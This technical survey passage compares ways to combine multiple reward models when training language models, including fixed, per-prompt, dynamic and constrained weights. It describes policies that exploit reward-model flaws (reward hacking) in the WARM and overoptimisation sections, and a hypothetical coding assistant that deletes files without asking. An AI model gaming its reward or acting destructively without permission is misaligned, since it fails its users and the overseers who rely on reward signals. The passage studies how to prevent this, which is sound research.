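Their reward model, ArmoRM, predicts scores for 19 qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small additional network reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. Wang's team trained this network with the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of responses, so that the weighted sum would favour the response that annotators preferred. Most of the scores rose with response length, and because the weights could not be negative, the total would have had the same bias. The team therefore subtracted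 a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, chosen so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with the verbosity score.

ArmoRM still fits the fixed-weight view because the network that sets its weights stays frozen while the policy trains. A given response to a given prompt therefore earns the same reward throughout training. ArmoRM is harder to audit than a single list of weights, though, because a reader has to inspect the weights for many prompts.

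ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model it was built on scored 83.6, and a reward model from NVIDIA with over 40 times as many parameters scored 89.3. Wang and colleagues did not report results for a version that used the same weights for every prompt, so their result doesn't show how much the per-prompt weights contributed.

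### Less weight for rules with scattered ratings

That comparison appears in Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, who tested several ways of weighting the same set of scores. A language model rated about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule, the researchers calculated the entropy of its ratings:

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of responses that received each rating. Entropy is zero if every response gets the same rating and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at identifying the response that people preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset and −0.96 on another.

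ENCORE turns this pattern into weights:

wₖ = e^(−Hₖ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(−Hⱼ/τ)

The constant τ controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. A very large τ makes all the weights equal, and a τ near zero gives almost all the weight to the rule with the lowest entropy. With the default τ of 2, a rule that spreads its ratings evenly over five levels has an entropy of 1.61 and gets 45% of the weight of a rule with zero entropy. The calculation uses only the ratings the developers already have, with no further training or human preferences.

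The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety tasks for reward models built on two different starting models.

| Weights | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.2% | 80.6% |
| Equal | 85.5% | 77.7% |
| Set per prompt by a network, as in ArmoRM | 86.0% | not tested |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 83.1% |

The per-prompt network beat equal weights by only half a point. This may understate its value, because every prompt in the test concerns safety, and the network helps most when prompts differ widely. ENCORE's advantage over equal weights is larger but comes mostly from individual tasks. On the first model, nearly all of it came from a set of questions that an assistant should not answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On the second, the largest gain was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 42.0% to 68.8%.

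The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than its results. Li and colleagues prove that if a rule does not rate better responses above worse ones, fitting weights with the Bradley-Terry loss leaves its weight near zero. They equate such rules with high-entropy rules, but entropy measures how evenly the ratings are spread, not whether they are right. A rule that used all five ratings equally often and ranked every pair correctly would have high entropy, and ENCORE would reduce its weight. Part of the gain may also have a simpler explanation. Rules with scattered ratings tend to have the widest spread, so reducing their weights may have partly the same effect as standardising the scores, and the study does not compare ENCORE with standardised scores.

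### Previewing a mixture before training

Fixed weights chosen for good reasons can still produce a policy that nobody wanted, and training a policy to find out takes a lot of compute. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) estimates the result beforehand from policies already trained on each reward separately.

The method follows from the formula for the best policy. If πₖ is the best policy for reward rₖ, then log(πₖ / π_start) equals rₖ / β plus a constant for each prompt. Adding these logarithms with weights α₁ to αₙ therefore gives the weighted sum of the rewards, and the best policy for that sum is

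π* ∝ π_start × (π₁ / π_start)^α₁ × … × (πₙ / π_start)^αₙ

Suppose the starting model writes scripts C and D equally often. A policy trained only for helpfulness writes D eight times as often as C, and one trained only for safety writes C four times as often as D. Developers can then calculate the effect of different weights without a new training run. With a weight of 1 on each reward, the combined policy would favour D by 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. Raising the safety weight to 2 would make it favour C by 16 to 8, or 2 to 1. At a safety weight of 1.5, it would write both equally often.

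For language models, PoEM applies the formula one token at a time, which is an approximation. Hamidieh and colleagues checked the approximation against policies trained on the mixtures, mostly using a model with 0.6 billion parameters. For three mixtures of correctness and length rewards in mathematics, the preview came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained policy's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average length. Policies trained on a single reward differed from the policy trained on the mixture by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens. With learned reward models, including mixtures of ArmoRM's helpfulness and harmlessness scores, the preview typically achieved 78% to 108% of the trained policy's gain in reward.

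PoEM can also find the weights. If developers have overall ratings for a sample of responses, they can use regression to find the mixture of existing rewards that best reproduces those ratings. They can judge whether to trust the preview by checking how well the fit predicts ratings left out of the regression. In tests on rewards that were not mixtures of the existing ones, 3 of 23 predictions with a good fit failed badly, compared with 15 of 27 with a poor fit.

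The preview requires one trained policy for each reward, and all of them must run together. Its formula also assumes constant weights, so there is no equivalent shortcut for schedules that adjust the weights in response to training progress. Hamidieh's team did not test whether PoEM predicts unintended effects, so it is unclear whether a preview would have revealed Llama's rule-breaking diagrams to Rombach and colleagues.

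### Averaging copies of one reward model

Fixed weights are easiest to justify when the reward models are copies trained to predict the same judgement. Equal weights are then the natural choice, and combining the copies helps cancel errors in individual copies that the policy could otherwise exploit.

Suppose three copies of a reward model give an ordinary response 4, 4 and 4.2, and give a response that exploits a flaw in the third copy 3, 3.2 and 7. The exploit has the higher average, 4.4 against 4.07. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score each response receives, so the ordinary response ranks higher, with 4 against 3. The minimum is only meaningful if the copies share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training does not guarantee.

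Both methods require every copy to score every response. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, avoids this by averaging the copies' parameters to make a single reward model. This works only if all copies start from the same pre-trained model. The team varied the order of the data, the training settings and the exact starting point to make the copies differ.

In a simplified mathematical model, they showed that averaging parameters also suppresses accidental patterns more strongly than averaging scores. If a share p of the copies learns to use some feature of the text, averaging scores gives that feature an influence proportional to p, and averaging parameters gives it p². With parameter averaging, a feature that 90% of copies learn therefore has an influence of 0.81, and one that 20% learn has an influence of 0.04. Consistent with this, when the researchers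 swapped a quarter of the training labels, the parameter average memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did.

In a summarisation task, a policy trained with an average of six copies of the reward model beat one trained with the best single copy 79.4% of the time, as judged by a language model that had also supplied the training labels. Averaging ten copies delayed reward hacking further but did not raise peak performance. No form of averaging removes biases that all the copies share, such as a bias towards long summaries.

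*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found much less benefit. It studied the common practice of repeating the cycle of collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, training a new reward model and training the policy again. A large reward model stood in for human annotators, so the researchers could measure the true reward. After four rounds, they compared using only the newest reward model with averaging the scores or the parameters of all four reward models.

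These methods performed similarly, and Wolf and colleagues advise developers to choose by how much compute each one needs. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds to train one reward model worked better. When Wolf's team increased the reward models from 70 to 160 million parameters, average and worst-case scoring improved most and came close to the results from pooled data. The results may differ from WARM's because Ramé's team trained all its copies on the same comparisons, whereas Wolf's team trained each copy on responses from a different stage of the policy. The results suggest that better data can matter more than the rule for combining scores, although Wolf's team did not test weights that change during training.

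### When one member makes the average worse

Equal weights are riskier when the reward models learn from different kinds of evidence. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) trained separate reward models for simulated robots on six types of computer-generated feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections. The robots learned from the reward models alone, and the researchers measured their performance by the simulator's true reward.

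The average of all six models matched the best single type for HalfCheetah, a running robot, but did no better than the typical single type for a two-legged walker. Giving more weight to whichever models were more certain about the current situation also failed in some cases, perhaps because the certainty estimates were unreliable.

A preliminary experiment with HalfCheetah helps explain the mixed results. Metz and colleagues standardised the scores of different reward models and averaged them in groups of two, three and four. Every pair without the corrections model beat both of its members. Groups that included corrections, which was the weakest type on its own, did worse. Giving corrections a fixed weight of zero would have prevented this, but the researchers could identify the weakest model only because they knew the true reward.

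A reward model's agreement with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well a robot trained on it would perform. In one environment, reward models that correlated strongly with the true reward produced mediocre performance, while in another, weakly correlated ones produced nearly expert performance. If language models behave similarly, the accuracy scores that support ArmoRM's and ENCORE's weights may be poor predictors of how well policies trained with those weights would perform.

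## The case for changing the weights during training

A policy learns some objectives faster than others, so weights that suit it at the start of training may not suit it later. On this view, training with fixed weights keeps putting effort into objectives the policy has already learned, when it should shift that effort to those on which the policy can still improve.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, measured how quickly a model learns different objectives by training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on one at a time. Answers reached their shortest after about 165 steps of training for brevity, while clarity peaked only after step 240 of training for clarity.

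The order in which a policy learns its objectives is hard to predict. In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Amazon to judge other models' answers, and its format reward levelled off after about 50 steps while correctness was still improving. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite when they trained a model to call software tools. Correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward rose quickly only after that. A schedule set in advance to shift weight from format to correctness would have suited the first model but not the second, which is a reason to adjust the weights by measured progress instead.

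A reward that every response earns in full does no harm under GRPO, since it adds nothing to the advantage. He et al. attribute the problem to rewards that are almost uniform, whose small remaining differences may be noise. In the following example, based on theirs, the policy has nearly mastered format and is just starting to learn correctness.

| Response | Format | Correctness | Sum | GRPO advantage |
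|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 | −0.82 |

Only response 1 made any progress on correctness, but the update reinforces response 2 for a tiny difference in format. Standardising each reward first, as GDPO does, still leaves response 2 ahead, by 0.84 to 0.32, because it enlarges the format differences along with the correctness ones.

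### Larger rewards for new trade-offs

Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first uses the Pareto front, the set of results in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. After every training step, they test the current version of the model, called a checkpoint, on a validation set. If the checkpoint extends the Pareto front, the next batch of responses receives larger rewards.

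They measure the extension by hypervolume. Each checkpoint's scores mark the corner of a box that starts at a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume HV is the total volume that the boxes cover, counting overlaps once. For a new checkpoint a and the set B of the best earlier ones,

ΔHV = HV(B ∪ {a}) − HV(B)

reward = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ) × (0.5 + 1.5 tanh(ΔHV))

The function tanh is close to ΔHV for small values and never exceeds 1, so the factor lies between 0.5 and 2.

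Suppose that one earlier checkpoint scored 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for clarity, another scored 0.6 for accuracy and 0.7 for clarity, and the reference point is zero. Together, their boxes cover an area of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. A new checkpoint that scores 0.7 on both raises the area to 0.54, so ΔHV is 0.02 and the factor is 0.53. A checkpoint that scored 0.7 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity would add no area, so the factor would be 0.5.

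The factor multiplies the whole sum, so it changes the size of the reward but not the balance between objectives. Standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common factor, so the change in size has no effect there. He and colleagues make the same point about constant scaling. Lu and colleagues do not state whether their version of GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In REINFORCE, an older algorithm that in its basic form uses the reward directly, the factor makes the whole update larger or smaller, much as a change in the learning rate would.

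Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics with three rewards, each 0 or 1 and each set by a simple rule. Accuracy required a match with the known answer, conciseness depended on a comparison with the average length of earlier responses, and clarity required explicit steps, marked by words such as "first" and "second". They compared the method with three sets of fixed weights:

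| Setting | Accuracy | Conciseness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

They ran each setting with GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others. In four of the nine comparisons, the hypervolume method had better average scores on all three objectives across the checkpoints on the Pareto front. The largest gain in accuracy, from 83.2% to 85.0%, came with GRPO. If the factor did cancel in GRPO, this gain was only chance variation between runs, and the smaller gains elsewhere are no more convincing.

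### Following the gradients

The second method does change the balance. For each objective i, Lu and colleagues calculate the gradient gᵢ, the direction in which the model's parameters should move to improve that objective alone. They then compare it with the sum of all the gradients:

Iᵢ = gᵢ · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

new wᵢ = wᵢ × exp(η Iᵢ / μ), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

The dot product Iᵢ is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared length of the objective's own gradient, which is large when there is still much to learn. The second is positive if improving this objective also helps the others, and negative if it harms them. The constants η and μ control how fast the weights change.

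For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, an accuracy gradient of (3, 1) and a conciseness gradient of (−1, 1). The gradients add up to (2, 2), so I is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8 for accuracy and −1 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 0 for conciseness. If both weights start at 0.5 and η/μ is 0.1, the accuracy weight is multiplied by e^0.8, or about 2.23, and the conciseness weight by 1. After rescaling, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31.

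The result depends on the scale of each reward. If conciseness ran from 0 to 3 instead of 0 to 1, its gradient would be (−3, 3), and I would be 4 for accuracy and 12 for conciseness. The new weights would be 0.31 and 0.69, the reverse of before. Lu and colleagues avoided this problem by using rewards that are all 0 or 1, but learned reward models don't share a scale.

The formula also still depends on a choice made by hand, which is to count every objective equally. Lu and colleagues derive the rule by finding the weights that would most improve the plain sum of all the objectives at the next step. Equal counting suits developers with no stated preference among the objectives, but not those who want safety to count double.

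During training, the weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy. The table gives accuracy, average length in tokens, and clarity, again averaged over the checkpoints on the Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Accuracy-focused | Balanced | Efficiency-focused | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 83.6%, 831, 0.948 | 83.0%, 861, 0.960 | 83.5%, 842, 0.950 | 83.6%, 650, 0.980 |
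| REINFORCE | 76.4%, 1,375, 0.830 | 76.0%, 1,336, 0.850 | 75.5%, 1,361, 0.825 | 80.2%, 1,202, 0.868 |
| RLOO | 81.5%, 1,100, 0.905 | 82.0%, 847, 0.937 | 83.0%, 824, 0.940 | 82.0%, 701, 0.980 |

With GRPO, the gradient method matched the accuracy of the best fixed weights and shortened the answers by more than a fifth. With RLOO, its answers were shorter and clearer, but the efficiency-focused weights were one point more accurate. Accuracy rose most with REINFORCE, where the baselines were weak. For comparison, balanced fixed weights had reached 79.8% accuracy with answers of 872 tokens under the training settings of the hypervolume experiment.

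Lu and colleagues also report better trade-offs on algebra problems, on a database-coding task that rewards both accuracy and security, and with three other models. Gains were limited for two more models, Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost accuracy whenever their answers became shorter. Changing the weights can shift effort between objectives, but it cannot remove a conflict like this one.

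The gradient method reached its Pareto fronts in about 63 steps on average, compared with 70 for fixed weights. But each step takes longer because the method needs a separate gradient for every reward. When He and colleagues reran it with two rewards, a training step took 159% to 189% longer than with equal weights. Lu and colleagues reduced the extra computation by calculating these gradients only for the middle layers of the model.

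### Distance from a target

Other rules need less computation because they use only the reward scores. One of the earliest for language models is Fast RL, from *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which raises the weight of whichever reward is lowest. It multiplies each weight by exp(−λr), where r is the reward's current score, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With λ = 1 and three equal weights, scores of 0.5 for relevance, 0.8 for factuality and 0.2 for completeness would give new weights of 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44.

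Unlike Lu and colleagues, they tested the rule with learned reward models. In question answering, it raised the average completeness score to 0.243, from 0.226 with fixed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Relevance stayed at 0.518 and factuality fell from 0.823 to 0.822. In a test with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harm, the share of safe responses rose from 44.3% to 44.9%, and the share that scored higher for helpfulness than the starting model's responses rose from 68.8% to 71.3%.

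Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary zero point, so "lowest" has no clear meaning when comparing them across reward models. If a developer subtracted 3 from every score of one reward model, Fast RL would treat that model as the weakest and keep raising its weight.

AdaReward, the rule in *JudgePanel*, gives each reward its own target. Qian and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to compare two answers by writing a discussion between several imagined judges and then a verdict. Four rewards scored the verdict, the quality of the discussion, its efficiency and its format. All four came from fixed rules, three of which used the correct verdict from labelled data.

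Every five steps, AdaReward calculates the gap δ between a reward's target and its current average, and adjusts the weight in two stages:

proposed w = w × (1 + 0.5δ) if the reward is below its target, or w × (1 + 0.1δ) if it is above

new w = 0.3 × old w + 0.7 × proposed w

The verdict reward starts with a weight of 5 and has a target of 0.95. If its average is 0.65, the gap is 0.30, the proposed weight is 5.75 and the new weight is 5.53. If the gap stayed at 0.30, the weight would reach 9.7 after seven updates and then stay almost constant, because Qian and colleagues set an upper limit of 10.

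In AdaReward, weights fall much more slowly than they rise. The target for format is 0.99, so even a perfect format score lowers its weight by only 0.07% per update. Format therefore loses influence mainly because the other weights rise.

| Training method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example discussions only | 89.5% | 83.8% |
| GRPO, fixed weights | 87.5% | 84.0% |
| GRPO, AdaReward | 90.0% | 85.6% |
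| GDPO, fixed weights | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| GDPO, AdaReward | 91.3% | 87.5% |

The scores measure how often the model picked the better answer on two standard tests. AdaReward added between 1.6 and 2.6 points in each comparison. With fixed weights, reinforcement learning improved little on imitation, and with GRPO it lowered accuracy on RewardBench, so nearly all of the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on changing the weights. Developers still have to choose the rule's starting weights, targets, limits and update speeds, but a target such as "correct format 99% of the time" is easier to explain than a weight of 2.

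### Relative variation within a batch

He and colleagues do without targets. Their method, SAW (stage-aware dynamic weighting), measures how much each reward still varies within the current batch, relative to its average:

CVₖ = standard deviation of reward k / mean of reward k

wₖ = CVₖ / (CV₁ + CV₂ + … + CVₙ)

In the example with four responses, the coefficient of variation (CV) is 0.02 for format and 1.73 for correctness, so correctness gets 99% of the weight. Response 1, the only one to make progress on correctness, then has an advantage of 1.73, and the others have negative advantages.

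For a reward that is either 0 or 1, the coefficient is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of responses that earn the reward. It is 0.33 if 90% of responses succeed, 1 if half do and 3 if 10% do. Two such rewards with success rates of 90% and 10% would have weights of 0.1 and 0.9. SAW therefore gives more weight to difficult objectives, even though the formula contains no measure of difficulty.

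Developers can still set priorities when the weights change. Doubling a reward doubles its standard deviation and its mean, so its coefficient of variation stays the same, and SAW can multiply the weight it calculates by a constant that the developer chose. This partly answers the objection that changing weights obscure what the developer wanted, since the priorities remain visible as separate numbers.

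He and colleagues tested SAW on the tool-calling task that Liu and colleagues had used for GDPO, with rule-based rewards for format and correctness. The table shows accuracy on a standard tool-calling benchmark.

| Qwen2.5 model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient method | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 32.6% | 33.4% | 33.5% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 33.8% | 33.9% | 34.0% |
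| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 36.3% | 35.6% | 36.4% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 35.6% | 36.4% | 36.6% |

SAW came first in every row, but it beat equal weights by only 0.1 to 1.0 points. Its clearest advantage over the gradient method is that it adds little training time, lengthening each step by less than 3%.

In a second task, the smaller model summarised Reddit posts, and a Google language model scored each summary from 0 to 10 on both quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same Google model supplied the training rewards and the final scores, so the gains show that SAW helped the policy satisfy this judge but don't establish that people would prefer the summaries.

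SAW is harder to apply to learned reward models, because the coefficient depends on where the reward scale has its zero. The coding assistant's helpfulness scores of 1, 2, 2 and 5 have a coefficient of 0.6, but adding 10 to each score lowers it to 0.12. When rewards can be negative, He and colleagues shift them by their lowest possible value. Learned reward models usually have no known lowest value, and He and colleagues leave open what to use instead.

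### Single criteria in a rubric

Objectives such as "quality" combine many requirements, and a policy may meet some of them long before others. *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the weights of the criteria within a rubric, a list of criteria for judging the response to a particular prompt. A language model scores the response on each criterion from 0 to 10, so the rewards are neither rule-based nor Bradley-Terry scores.

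For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses, and the method proceeds as follows:

1. It compares every pair of responses by their weighted totals, using the original weights. Each response gains 1 or 2 points for a win and loses as many for a defeat.
2. It averages the scores for each criterion, counting the better responses more heavily, and divides by 10. The result is the criterion's saturation P, which is 1 if the criterion is fully met.
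3. It multiplies each original weight by (1 − P)² and rescales the weights so that their total stays the same.
4. It repeats the comparisons with the new weights and trains on those results.

Suppose a user asks for a story told in the first person. Fluency and staying in role have equal weights, with saturations of 0.9 and 0.4. The factors are 0.01 and 0.36, so the new weights are 0.03 and 0.97. Under the original weights, a response that scores 10 for fluency and 4 for staying in role would beat one that scores 8 and 5, by 7.0 to 6.5. With the new weights, it loses 4.2 to 5.1.

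Huang and colleagues trained three Qwen models and tested them on six benchmarks covering writing, conversation, science and health. They started from equal weights or from weights that GPT-4o suggested.

| Model | Equal weights: fixed, Focal | GPT-4o weights: fixed, Focal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.5, 45.7 | 43.3, 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0, 60.0 | 58.6, 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5, 67.9 | 66.4, 68.9 |

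The scores are averages over the six benchmarks. Focal Reward improved all six, by 1.3 to 2.5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B on general prompts, it raised the share of responses that passed the hardest criteria from 39.2% to 47.4%, while the share that passed easy criteria changed little, from 88.6% to 88.2%. The responses also became about a fifth shorter, which saved more computation than the small amount needed to calculate the weights.

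To test whether the weights have to keep changing, Huang and colleagues calculated the Focal weights at the start of training and then froze them. The average on the four general benchmarks fell from 48.6 to 46.0, about the same as with equal weights. This is more direct evidence for changing the weights than a comparison with arbitrary constants, because both versions used the same formula. Weights suited to the untrained model did not stay suitable, but some other constants might have worked as well as the changing ones.

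### One reward model at a time

Developers can train on one reward model at a time and learn which to use, instead of adjusting a sum. *LASeR* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to discover which machine pays best while losing as little as possible on the others. In LASeR, each machine is a reward model.

For each batch of prompts, the algorithm represents the prompts as a list of numbers c and selects the reward model with the highest value of

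predicted payoff for c + α × uncertainty of the prediction

The second term makes rarely used reward models more likely to be selected. The selected model ranks the policy's responses, and the policy trains on pairs of higher-ranked and lower-ranked responses. The payoff is the negative of the training loss, so it is higher when the policy quickly learns to tell the responses the reward model prefers from those it rejects. The selected model can change with every prompt if each batch contains only one prompt, but Nguyen and colleagues used larger batches to save time.

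LASeR chooses one learned reward model to score each training batch. On reasoning tasks, Llama 3 8B was 2.67 percentage points more accurate when trained with LASeR than when trained on averaged scores, and 1.45 points more accurate than when trained with the best single reward model. On everyday instructions, with four reward models to choose from, LASeR's responses won 72.7% of comparisons against those from training on averaged scores and 56.3% against those from training with the best single model. Training with LASeR took about half as long as with averaging, which needs scores from every reward model for each batch.

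Each update, however, ignores all but one of the reward models. This matters little if they all estimate overall quality and differ mainly in which topics they judge well, as in LASeR's experiments, but it matters much more if one measures helpfulness and another safety. If only the helpfulness model scored a batch, training would reinforce the coding assistant's script D, which deletes files without asking, and the policy would have to unlearn that behavior in a later batch.

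A medical question-answering system at Alibaba keeps every reward in use. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined Bradley-Terry reward models for correctness and helpfulness with rubric scores, a model of user feedback and simple rules for things such as citations. Before reinforcement learning, they had the starting model answer a set of questions and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each reward. They used these numbers to standardise the rewards throughout training, so the units stay fixed as the policy improves, whereas in GDPO they shift.

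The team first tried to make all the rewards contribute equally. At each step, they calculated

share of reward k = wₖ × average of reward k / the sum of the same product over all rewards

and lowered the weight of any reward whose share was too large. If format averaged 0.9 and reasoning 0.3, the rule would keep adjusting until reasoning had three times the weight of format. In practice, the weights and rewards swung back and forth. The policy learned format quickly, so the rule cut its weight and raised the weight on reasoning, which the policy could not yet improve. Xu and colleagues explain that this mostly amplified noise and made the policy forget the format, after which the rule raised the weight on format again. The reward for calling an image search collapsed late in training.

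The replacement multiplies each reward's hand-set base weight by three factors. The first is exp(α × shortfall from a target score), which rises when the reward lags and returns to 1 when it reaches its target. The second, meant to protect patients, is exp(β × (0.5 − p)) when p, the average confidence that responses are acceptable, is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The third reduces the weight of rewards that duplicate others, to address the double counting in ordinary sums. If α and β are both 1, a reward that is 0.5 short of its target with p = 0.4 gets exp(0.5) × exp(0.1) ≈ 1.82 times its base weight, before any reduction for overlap.

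Unlike the equal-contribution rule, the first two factors never lower a weight below its base value, so the policy keeps its incentive to maintain what it has learned. But the safety factor responds to an average, which can hide the rare dangerous answers that Xu and colleagues want to prevent. If 95 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and five have 0.05, the average is about 0.91 and the factor stays at 1.

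### Training statistics do not reveal wrong scores

All these methods use numbers that training already produces or can easily produce: averages, spreads, gradients and losses. These can show that a reward has stopped rising or that responses still differ, but not whether the reward model is right.

If a reward model gave random scores, those scores would never become uniform, so SAW would keep giving it weight long after the policy had mastered the useful rewards. A criterion that the judge consistently misreads would look unmet, and Focal Reward would increasingly emphasise it. LASeR's bandit favours rankings that are easy to learn, so it could favour a reward model that always ranks the longer answer higher, because those rankings are very consistent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Fast RL cannot distinguish good reward models from bad ones.

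A reward that no longer varies may also have measured too little. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the correctness reward had almost stopped varying by about step 35, and SAW treats this as a sign that little remains to learn. But the finished models solved only about a third of the benchmark, which includes longer conversations and other tasks unlike the training examples. Similarly, a perfect clarity score in Lu and colleagues' experiments shows only that every answer met the rule about explicit steps, and a reader may still be unable to follow the reasoning.

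The medical system shows how this can matter for safety. One of its rewards comes from a fact-checker that splits an answer into statements and compares each with medical sources. In tests, the fact-checker recognised 92% of the correct statements but only 35% of the incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues present the safety factor as a response to this weakness, but the factor uses the fact-checker's own scores. If the fact-checker accepts a false statement about a drug, the average confidence rises and nothing triggers an increase in the weight on correctness.

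## The case for limits and conditions instead of weights

Most of the rules in the previous section change how much each score counts, but they still add the scores together, so a high score on one objective can make up for failure on another. With a safety weight of 2, script C, which lists the files and waits for confirmation, earns 8 points. A script that deletes files without asking and scores 0 for safety would beat it with a helpfulness score of 9. A higher safety weight would increase the helpfulness score this script needs to win, but it couldn't rule the script out, because learned helpfulness scores have no upper limit.

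A weighted sum also keeps rewarding extra safety after a response is safe enough. With any safety weight above 2, a flat refusal that scores 0 and 4 beats script C. Many objectives are really requirements. A script should ask before it deletes anything, but asking five times adds no benefit. On this view, training should meet such requirements and then stop optimizing for them.

### A threshold and a multiplier

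Constrained training maximises one reward and sets thresholds for the others. For the coding assistant, developers could maximise average helpfulness on the condition that average safety is at least θ. The standard method combines the two parts in one expression, called the Lagrangian:

L = average helpfulness + λ × (average safety − θ)

The multiplier λ acts as a weight on safety, but nobody chooses its value. Each policy update tries to raise L, and a second update then adjusts the multiplier:

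new λ = max(0, λ + η × (θ − average safety))

The constant η sets the step size. The multiplier rises while average safety is below the threshold and falls while safety is above it. Suppose θ is 2, η is 1 and λ starts at 0.

| Step | Average safety | New multiplier | Total for C | Total for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 + 1.2 = 1.2 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 | 7.1 | 5 |
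| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4 | 6.2 | 5 |

At first only helpfulness counts, so D scores highest. After one step the multiplier is high enough for C to overtake D. The multiplier peaks at 1.7 and falls once the policy exceeds the threshold, so it never gets high enough for refusals to score highest.

Thresholds do not remove every weight. In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026), requirements get multipliers, but objectives without a threshold still need ordinary preference weights.

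The multiplier is also similar to a fixed weight. When training penalises the policy for drifting from the starting model, each value of λ has exactly one best policy. If λ settles at 1.6, a fixed sum with a safety weight of 1.6 has the same best policy, so constrained training is a way to find that weight. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) reverses the roles in one example, maximising a learned safety score while requiring an average helpfulness score of at least −0.6473. The starting policy fell short by 0.2394. The final policy, which uses a single multiplier value, fell short by 0.0006 in training and met the requirement on test data.

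### Where a score stops tracking quality

Thresholds can also limit reward hacking. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges to study how optimising an imperfect reward model too far can lower true quality. With several reward models, each may stop being useful at a different score.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) located these turning points for GPT-2, a small language model they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's wording matched the real reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged true quality by averaging several other automatic measures of the text rather than by using human ratings.

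The researchers first trained on one reward at a time, with no penalty for drift. As each reward increased, quality rose, peaked and then fell. But the two rewards were correlated, so the separate peaks did not give the best combination. The researchers then fitted a surface that predicted quality from both rewards and took its highest point. Thresholds from this joint peak worked better than thresholds from the separate peaks.

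The most successful version kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while holding both rewards at their thresholds. Its multipliers could become negative, so the policy lost reward for exceeding a threshold. Over five runs, this version achieved higher final quality than PPO with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the team used ten runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds. When both methods trained for three times as long, the constrained method was more stable.

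The thresholds had to be fairly accurate, because setting them 10% too high or too low reduced final quality. Moskovitz and colleagues also tested a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run, which saved a lot of computation. All these methods need some access to the true measure of quality, which for a real assistant would mean occasionally pausing training to ask people.

The multiplier can also react too slowly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the method with a learned reward model. The smooth function that kept the multipliers between −1 and 1 left them high for too long after the policy had met its constraints. The paper replaced this function with clipping.

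### A cost model with a meaningful zero

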